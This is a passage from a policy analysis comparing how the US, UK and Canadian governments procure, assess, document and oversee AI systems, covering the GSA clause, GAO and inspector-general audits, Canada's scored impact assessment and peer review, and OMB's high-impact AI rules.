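In M-26-04, OMB promised sample contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA has since written a binding clause for its own contracts, and the clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

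The wording on the principles changed with each draft. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the first two in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied, while the June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to ensure it. Crowell (2026) notes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* that the June draft also excused contractors from providing documentation that would reveal trade secrets. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft and Nvidia also had objections.

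GSA then softened the clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops the ban on partisan judgements and requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks, and the government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its politics, but the shorter clause gave it less room to do so.

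The government's right to run its own tests matters more to an approving official than the argument over wording, because those tests produce evidence that the supplier did not select. The clause also gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less accurate. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day could give 7,000 answers in that time, so the Energy Department's advance notice would suit a benefits office better.

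Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and has not yet conducted a formal rulemaking.

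### What went wrong in 13 purchases

Documents help only if the agency has someone who can judge them and a contract that lets it act. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines 13 AI purchases by GSA and the departments of defence, homeland security and veterans affairs. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements, all signed before M-26-04. Officials at all four agencies said they had trouble finding technical experts, writing requirements and deciding how to test. The auditors did not choose a representative sample, so the report cannot show how common each problem is.

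The disaster agency FEMA bought a tool that helped write plans for reducing damage from natural hazards. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and found that it could not make the vendor test the tool after the purchase. The military's Maven program, which analyses aerial and satellite images, began without clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. No one had written down what the chatbot was for, and a model card from the developer could hardly supply that information.

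Agencies also failed to pass on what they learned. FEMA staff found that a program for assessing storm damage from aerial images did poorly at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record, so other FEMA staff using the same contract had no way of knowing about the weakness. FEMA renewed the arrangement for another year. The veterans department retired a program that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses because the improvement did not justify its cost. The department did not record the lessons either, although it was buying other tools for suicide prevention.

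GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and share them through a common repository, and all four agreed. Suppliers cannot put an agency's own experience with a model in a model card. As examples of better practice, GAO describes how Maven later gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones, and how GSA is testing the reliability of competing models before it signs multiyear contracts.

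### The UK's public record

M-26-04 does not require American agencies to publish the documents they collect from suppliers. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, by contrast, the department that uses a tool writes a public record of it. The government launched the standard in 2021 and announced in 2024 that it would become compulsory for central departments. It also applies to arm's-length public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so a department that fails to publish breaks no law. Local councils and police forces can take part voluntarily.

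A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if the public interacts with it directly. The record has two tiers. The first is a short description in plain language of what the tool does and why the department uses it, with a contact address. The second covers:

- who is responsible for the tool, and which companies supplied it
- its purpose, its benefits and the alternatives the department considered
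- how staff use its output, what training they need and how a member of the public can appeal
- the models and data behind it, and how well it performs
- the risks, and the impact assessments that the department has carried out.

The UK's public record goes well beyond a model card because it includes details a supplier cannot know, such as who will review an automated recommendation and where a claimant can complain.

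Departments can withhold information for reasons similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security, commercial confidentiality or the risk that people will use the details to evade checks. They are supposed to leave out only the sensitive parts and publish the rest.

Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. More have followed, including the one for GOV.UK Chat, but the public can tell little about coverage from the number of records without knowing how many tools should have one.

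### A fairness analysis that the public had to request

The benefits system shows what may go unpublished. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, usually wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent advance requests for staff to review. In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated groups fairly. The public learned the results that December, when the Guardian reported on the analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

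The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not cover race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment. The department concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination, and stressed that a person always makes the final decision. But a person who reviews only the cases a program selects cannot correct an unfair selection, as with DUO's home visits in the Netherlands. A claimant with no money may also wait longer for an advance while staff look at her request.

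The released copy hid which age groups and nationalities the model selected more often. Officials argued that fraudsters could exploit this information. That argument is plausible for some features, such as a pattern of bank transfers that a fraudster could avoid. It is weaker for age, which an honest claimant cannot change, although a criminal with many stolen identities could choose the ones least likely to raise suspicion.

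People outside the department cannot tell whether the disparities matter without knowing their size. "Statistically significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model wrongly flagged 5.0% of 100,000 people in one group and 5.3% of 100,000 in another, the difference would be statistically significant but small in practice. A gap between 5% and 15% would also be statistically significant. The department could have published rates for broad groups without revealing how the model reaches its scores.

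The UK standard would not necessarily have revealed this. It has a performance field, but departments choose the measures, and they can summarise an impact assessment without giving any rates. A record could therefore be complete and still omit the results of the fairness analysis.

### The three documents compared

The table compares the original model card with the American request and the British record. "If asked" marks the enhanced items that an American agency may request. None of the three requires the items in the last four rows.

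| Field | Model card, as proposed | US request, M-26-04 | UK record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | As far as possible | Usually a summary | Yes |
| System prompts | No | If asked | No separate field |
| Changes by a reseller or integrator | No | If asked | No separate field |
| Test results | Yes | Usually benchmark scores | Yes, on measures the department chooses |
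| Results by demographic group | Yes, including combinations | No | Not necessarily |
| Tests for political bias | No | If asked | No |
| Human review and appeals | No | No | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Only a discussion of possible harms | No | Yes, at least in summary |
| Pass marks fixed before testing | No | No | No |
| Error rate of the staff or process it replaces | No | No | No |
| Results on the agency's own cases | No | No | No |
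| A named official's acceptance of the remaining risks | No | No | No |

The "decision thresholds" entry in a model card gives the scores at which a program flags someone, such as Amsterdam's 0.56, not the error rate at which an agency would refuse to deploy the program. The UK record identifies who is responsible for a tool, but that person does not have to state which risks they accepted or why.

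## Canada's scored impact assessment and peer review

In Canada, a named official has to approve a federal department's use of an automated decision system. The official's rank depends on the score from a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments complete it under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in effect since April 2019. The directive covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as who gets a benefit or a visa.

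Scoring is meant to match the safeguards to the risk. If every system needed outside experts and ministers' approval, departments might give up on harmless software or look for ways round the rules. Rules suited to harmless software would be too weak for a program that assesses visa applicants. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire and the directive, and amended them on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the improvements.

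### How the score works

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
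| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk questions cover, for example, whether the algorithm is hard to explain and whether a decision's effects are reversible. The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as an audit trail and a way for people to challenge decisions.

The system's level depends on its risk points as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), it first deducts 15% from the system's risk points.

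Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 59 mitigation points, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62, its risk score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II.

A department with 59 points therefore has a strong incentive to find three more, and the easiest points to gain may have little to do with its most serious risk. For example, one mitigation question is whether the department has published its process for testing data for bias. Publishing a document it already has could be quicker than making the system more accurate. A department with 20 points has no scoring incentive to aim for 50, nor does one with 62 to aim for 77. Consultation is worth only 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the deduction with 62 of the other 67.

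In the system's defence, 62 points is hard to reach. The questionnaire's mitigation measures include posting the system's data on a public website and cutting the system off from all other computers, and a benefits office could hardly agree to either. The deduction also changes the level only for raw scores a little above a boundary, roughly 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150. The Secretariat could make the deduction grow gradually with the mitigation score, so that 59 and 62 points earned almost the same reduction. The four levels would still have boundaries, but a single mitigation point could no longer earn a department the whole 15% deduction.

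### Unknown answers and self-scoring

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that can't tell whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A team that has not found out how long the harm from a wrong decision could last would record it as brief. If unknown answers lowered the raw score in the example above by ten points, to 85 or about 50%, the system would be in Level II without any deduction.

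The instruction is easier to defend for the first assessment, which departments complete at the start of the design phase, when they can't know much. But they must complete a second one before launch, and a risk that is still unknown by then is a reason for caution. Giving unknown risks the highest score then would encourage departments to investigate them. For a few questions, including whether the training data contain biases, departments can answer "unsure" but must explain why.

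A department that knows the facts about a system still has to judge how serious they are. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), it rates the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains each rating. Two honest teams could rate the same system differently, and a team that wants to launch soon has a reason to choose the lower rating. The first assessment also gives credit for plans, since many of its mitigation questions are about what the department will do, while the second assessment covers what it has done.

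Another problem with adding up the points is that a system with the worst effects the questionnaire allows could still fall below Level III. The maximum for impact and decision together is 60 points, which is 36% of the total and falls in Level II. The system would need about 26 more points from other areas to reach Level III. It would probably get them, because such a system is likely to use sensitive data, but a rule could guarantee at least Level III for any system capable of very serious, irreversible harm.

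### What each level requires

The table summarises the requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments. The final directive has different section numbers and may differ in other details, but the current peer review guide gives the same number of experts.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
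|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Staff monitor quality and can override decisions | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A public account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
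| Training | Basic, suited to each person's role | Same as Level I | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The assistant deputy minister here is the senior civil servant responsible for the program that will use the system. The deputy head runs the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

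In the earlier example, the deduction moved the system from Level III to Level II. Under the draft, the system could then refuse an application without any official considering the case. A department could earn points for some safeguards and then drop the one that matters most to the applicant. Approval would pass from the head of the department to the person in charge of the program that would use the system, but the peer review requirement would stay the same.

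The draft strengthened the requirements for the lower levels. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II needed no approval, and Level I required neither staff training nor a notice telling people about the automation. The 2023 version required departments to develop processes for testing data and models for bias and other sources of unfairness. The draft added accuracy and human rights to the tests but still set no pass mark, so a department could launch a system with any accuracy result that its senior official accepted.

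AIGS Canada, an AI governance group, asked for further requirements in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Preparing one would take more work than completing a questionnaire, but the department would have to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, which a score cannot show. The requirement would make the most sense at Levels III and IV.

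### How peer review works

A department with a Level II, III or IV system chooses its own reviewer. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, candidates include academics, researchers from civil society, specialists from other governments or federal departments, and private contractors. They should have at least five years' relevant work experience, though a department may accept education in place of some of it. The review needs both technical and ethical expertise, so the Secretariat recommends more than one reviewer even where the directive requires only one.

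Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, such as previous work on the system, ties to the department or payment for the review. The department can pay them a fair fee if it documents the payment. The Secretariat advises departments to choose outside reviewers, whereas US federal policy relies on review within the agency. The Secretariat also warns departments against reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

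The review should take place when the reviewer can examine the actual system and the department still has time to fix problems. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months. The department supplies the completed questionnaire, details of the data and model, test results, and a summary of what people said in consultations. It should also volunteer known weaknesses, such as incomplete training data.

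The reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If the answers are wrong, the review stops until the department resolves the discrepancies, because the other requirements depend on the level. This is the main outside check on self-scoring. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the check most likely to expose the mistake. The Secretariat could close this gap by having someone outside the project check a random sample of Level I assessments.

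The reviewer then considers questions such as these:

- Are the data good enough for this use, and do they represent the people the system will affect?
- Is the model suitable, and has the department tested it for bias?
- Does the department have legal authority to collect the personal information?
- Can people get a meaningful explanation and challenge a refusal?
- Has the department tested the system under realistic conditions, and who is accountable for it once it is running?

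Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they do not have to reproduce the department's results. A reviewer who reads the test report could notice that nobody tested the system on older applicants, but could easily miss a programming error that made every figure too favourable. An outside audit that runs its own tests would be more likely to find that error.

The final report names the reviewers and the model version, confirms the impact level, and separates major issues from minor ones. A major issue is a significant concern about the project's validity or quality, and often requires substantial changes before launch. At Levels II and III, several reviewers can combine their work in one report. Level IV requires at least two independent reports, so one reviewer's doubts are less likely to be left out for the sake of compromise.

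The department responds with the changes it will make or its reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister considers the report and the response before launch, but the reviewer cannot block the launch. The department must publish the review in English and French before the system goes into use. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer. The Secretariat encourages but does not require departments to publish their responses, so the public may learn that a reviewer found a major problem without learning whether anyone fixed it.

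### What a reader can learn from a published assessment

Canada's immigration department has published several assessments of systems that process applications. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists one from September 2023 for work permits, including those for recent graduates, and another from August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport program. A more recent one covers software that sorts applications for visitor records, which let people extend their stay in Canada. It comes with a peer review by Shared Services Canada (2026), the government's IT agency, which is outside the immigration department, as the Secretariat advises, but part of the same government.

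The questionnaire largely determines what an applicant or journalist can learn from such an assessment. Departments must name the responsible assistant deputy minister, describe the system's role in the decision, explain why they chose the model, and state whether they consulted the people it will affect most. They must also report how well they currently meet their service targets. This is closer to a baseline than anything in the model card, the American request or the British record. But service targets often concern waiting times, and an office that meets them may still make many wrong decisions.

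The department has to report whether it found differences in the system's performance across groups, whether they are justified and what it did about them. But the questionnaire has no separate fields for error rates or the number of people in each test, so a department could answer with a short description that doesn't show readers how the system treats different groups.

These numbers matter even if officers, rather than the triage software, make every refusal. In an invented example, the software marks 60% of applications from country A as simple, and 20% of those from country B. Officers finish simple cases in 5 days and the rest in 40. The average wait is 19 days for applicants from country A and 33 days for those from country B. To judge whether the difference is fair, a reader would need the selection rate for each nationality and evidence of how many cases in each group really are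 simple.

The 2025 questions come closer to addressing this problem. They cover whether people could suffer if the department does *not* use the tool on their case, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. A department that answers them carefully might discover the 33-day wait before applicants do, but it doesn't have to publish the figure.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps manage employment insurance workloads lists a backlog of cases and lower costs among the department's reasons for automation. At the model's impact level, the directive then in force required no staff training and no approval before the model could operate.

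### Late and missing assessments

In its 2022 *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged that the directive's early rules gave no date for publishing an assessment, left the timing of peer review unclear and did not require departments to publish anything about the review. A department could therefore have published its assessment months after the system began affecting people. The 2023 directive required departments to publish the assessment and either the peer review or a summary of the review before launch.

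A deadline helps only if someone notices when a department misses it. Participants in the 2022 consultation asked for a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. By late November 2025 the government had released an early version of an AI register, which officials assembled from sources including published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. Outsiders can now compare the register with the published assessments and ask about any gaps, though some listed systems may fall outside the directive.

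The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a further check before launch. The responsible assistant deputy minister would approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. The proposal was probably adopted in some form, because the current questionnaire's instructions refer to two reporting requirements and the 2023 directive had only one. This check would make a named official answerable for a false statement, but the Secretariat would still depend on departments to report their own compliance.

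Another proposal is for departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. A high override rate might point to an error that the tests missed. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the system may be accurate or staff may be accepting its output without checking.

It is also unclear how far an affected person could rely on the directive in court. In a legal analysis that uses the directive as an example, Mabkhout argues that government directives are not truly binding in law. The 2023 version provided for consequences under the Financial Administration Act, but imposing them is up to the Treasury Board. An applicant whose case went through an unassessed system would not automatically get a new decision.

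### Systems outside the directive

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own legislation. This is a large gap because the agency pays child benefits as well as collecting tax, much like the Dutch tax office in the childcare scandal. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, but it covers the defence department. The 2024 review proposed ending a separate exemption for officers of Parliament, such as the auditor general and the privacy commissioner.

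Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Significant modifications would include upgrading a system's analytical capabilities, applying it to new groups of people or using it for another service. They would not include security patches, ordinary maintenance or retraining that does not significantly affect how the model works. The exception for retraining is reasonable, but a department has to test the retrained model to know whether the exception applies.

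Within these limits, the directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, provided they replace or assist human judgment. It also covers pilots that affect real people, so a department could not avoid an assessment by calling its system experimental. It rightly includes programs that only summarise an applicant's file for an officer, since an omission from the summary could lead to a refusal.

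It is less clear whether the directive covers chatbots used by the public. The Secretariat lists a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers as within scope, and one that directs the public to government websites as outside it. A chatbot that answers questions about benefits falls between the two. It makes no administrative decision, so a department could reasonably conclude that the directive does not apply. But a person who doesn't apply for a benefit because the chatbot gave a wrong answer has no decision to challenge.

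## The US rule for high-impact federal AI

Canadian departments add up points to determine which safeguards a system needs. American federal agencies instead decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact". If it is, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices or stop using the AI. None of these practices is compulsory for other uses.

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set this rule on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum mainly urges agencies to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy, but it keeps many of the safeguards from the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which it replaced. It covers federal departments and agencies, including independent regulators, but not national security systems, and the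 intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices. It also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a benefits calculator that underpaid thousands of people because of a mistake in its rules. Canada's directive does cover such programs.

### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

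- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

A use can meet this definition even if a person makes the final decision.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing people who want to enter the country, screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding who gets a benefit, and detecting fraud against government services. An official who determines that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each such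 determination with its justification.

Most disputes will concern the words "a principal basis". Vought accepts that a tool can operate in one of the listed areas without its output being a principal basis for anything. But the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action, so an official could argue that the presumption never applied to a particular tool and that nothing needs to be put in writing.

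A chatbot that answers questions about benefits is hard to classify, as it was in Canada, because it makes no decision itself. But OMB's list mentions people's "ability to apply for" benefits, which a wrong answer clearly affects, so a careful agency would treat the chatbot as high-impact.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, uses broader wording for audits. According to the personal finance site Money, IRS policy counts AI as high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer will face an audit. This wording is easier to apply because staff do not have to agree on how much weight the AI's output carried. The policy also has a senior AI official review claims that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, and override them when necessary.

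### The seven practices and what counts as testing

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment before deployment
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
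- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

The tests have to reflect the results the agency expects in real use, and the agency must also plan how to reduce the risks. Agencies often buy AI as an online service and cannot inspect the code, the model or the training data, but Vought still requires them to test it. They can send the service questions and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back.

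The first method gives better evidence because the agency sees the outputs itself. With the second, it has to trust the vendor's report, and the vendor could train the next version on the test questions. Vought encourages agencies to check for such training, but in his procurement advice rather than in the minimum practices. An agency with 500 test cases could send a random 300 to the vendor and run the other 200 itself. If the vendor reported 95% accuracy and the agency found 80%, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency should find the cause before launch.

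Each agency decides how much testing is enough. M-25-21 sets no pass marks, prescribes no test method or number of cases, and does not require results for each demographic group. The memo lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the sources of risk, yet none of the seven practices requires red-teaming. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide what level is appropriate.

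OMB had good reason not to set a single pass mark for the whole government. A tool that helps doctors review breast exams and one that removes personal details from documents need different measures, and their mistakes do different amounts of harm. But OMB could have required each agency to write down its own pass mark before testing. Without that requirement, an agency can call almost any result appropriate and still claim to have followed the rule.

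### The impact assessment and the signature

The impact assessment brings the evidence together for the official who accepts the risk. It has seven required parts.

| Part | What the agency must document |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for, and its expected benefit compared with existing processes |
| Data and model | Whether the data and the model's abilities suit the purpose, how the agency collected and prepared the data and, when applicable, what they contain about legally protected groups |
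| Possible impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects of not using AI, and plans to reduce harm |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and the tests that a significant modification will require |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings |
| Independent review | Concerns and gaps identified by a reviewer |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk |

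M-25-21 comes closer to requiring a human baseline than M-26-04, OMB's rule on buying language models, does, because it calls for a comparison with existing processes. But the comparison concerns benefits, and the agency can make it in words instead of numbers. An office could write that the AI will answer claimants sooner than staff do without finding out how often staff give wrong answers.

The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must not have been involved in developing the AI. An insider can see confidential files and probably knows how the service works, but Vought does not bar them from reporting to the executive who wants the AI launched. The reviewer only looks for problems in the impact assessment and, like Canada's peer reviewers, does not have to rerun any tests.

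The reviewer cannot block a launch, but the agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk at the time of the decision. This is useful because an official who was warned in writing cannot later blame the project team for hiding the warning.

Vought wants the power to accept risk held at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably by someone accountable for the program's results. A program manager understands the service better than a department head and will have to deal with the complaints if it fails. But the manager may also have a backlog to clear and a budget set on the assumption that the AI will clear it. M-25-21 doesn't require a more senior official to accept the risk of a more dangerous use, although an agency can adopt such a rule itself. In Canada, the approving official's rank rises with the system's score.

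The official's signature does not replace the agency's separate security authorisation. The public does not necessarily see what the official signed. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but they do not have to publish the impact assessments.

### Pilots and waivers

An agency can pilot a high-impact use without completing the seven practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. When possible, the agency should give people enough notice to choose whether to take part. It must still apply the practices where practicable.

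Some exemption for pilots makes sense because they can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as Amsterdam's did. But a pilot can also harm the applicants in it. Vought does not define "limited", so a pilot with thousands of claimants might qualify. An agency can protect applicants by keeping appeals and human review in place from the start, since most benefit programs already have both.

For a use beyond the pilot stage, the agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, but cannot delegate this power. The officer must first assess the risks of that particular system, then explain in writing why following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, an agency might waive public consultation on a tool that it needs within days of an epidemic starting. The officer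 must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and setting up the independent review, so the same person may promote AI, arrange the review and decide who can skip it. The report to OMB gives someone outside the agency a chance to object, provided OMB reads it critically.

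### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had one year to put the practices in place for high-impact AI. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had the most to do among the agencies whose figures FedScoop gives. It filled in all nine compliance fields in its inventory for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and the State Department's inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired.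 The deadline therefore probably took some AI out of service, but a completed inventory field does not show how well anyone tested the AI still in use.

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and that staff were still developing the monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. Without a waiver or a pilot exemption, both agencies should have switched these uses off.

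Some agencies had changed AI uses from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the EPA did it for an AI system for managing records. The seven practices no longer applied to these uses.

The departments of transportation, commerce, health, justice and homeland security had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. They may have completed the work without publishing it, but the public cannot tell. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and search a database for a matching face. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse, because "people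 knew this deadline was coming up". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since the earlier March 2024 memorandum.

Waivers were rare. The Energy Department reported one for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The chief AI officer waived the independent review even though the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver. This may be caution or a clerical error, but either way it suggests that the labels in the inventories need checking before anyone counts them.

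### What auditors found afterwards

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it to demand an appeal or an impact assessment. OMB can ask agencies to show that they have complied. Much of the public evidence on compliance comes from GAO (Congress's audit office) and inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal agencies).

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found problems with the IRS's AI inventory that would undermine classification. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The inventory left out several tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, and an agency cannot reliably classify tools it has not listed. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency, although this belongs in the first part of an impact assessment.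 Another 65 entries were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so outsiders could not check about half of the inventory.

The IRS's research and analytics group, which produces the inventory, told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS still planned to use more AI, but had not identified the skills it was missing. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one for a workforce plan.

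The tax agency's inspector general then looked at how the IRS managed risk, in a report that Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that only one of five AI uses had documents describing the testing. Managers told the inspector general that they had checked the data, and acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. But the inspector general found that they had not prioritised recording or standardising the checks. The checks may well have taken place, but an official who has to sign for the risk cannot judge a check that nobody recorded, and the next team cannot repeat it.

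The IRS told the inspector general that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. It effectively conceded that it was using some of these systems without complete assessments. M-25-21 required the IRS to stop using those systems in April unless a waiver or pilot exemption applied.

The Department of Agriculture also missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, which cites an audit by the department's inspector general. The inspector general found that the department had prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends that the department assess the risks and overall impact of an AI technology before allowing it on the network, and continually review its inventory.

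At the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, the inspector general found no process for identifying high-impact uses. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board either. In April, before this finding, the SBA was one of several agencies that listed no high-impact uses in their inventories. Because the SBA had no process for identifying such uses, their absence from its inventory is almost no evidence that it had none.

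The inspector general thought that an SBA pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, since detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Managers who wanted to rebut that presumption should have explained their reasons in writing to the chief AI officer. The pilot was also missing from the inventory, although OMB guidance requires agencies to list pilots too, according to FedScoop's coverage of an earlier GAO report. GAO had recommended in that report that the SBA establish procedures for reporting its AI uses. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

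### Is reclassification evasion?

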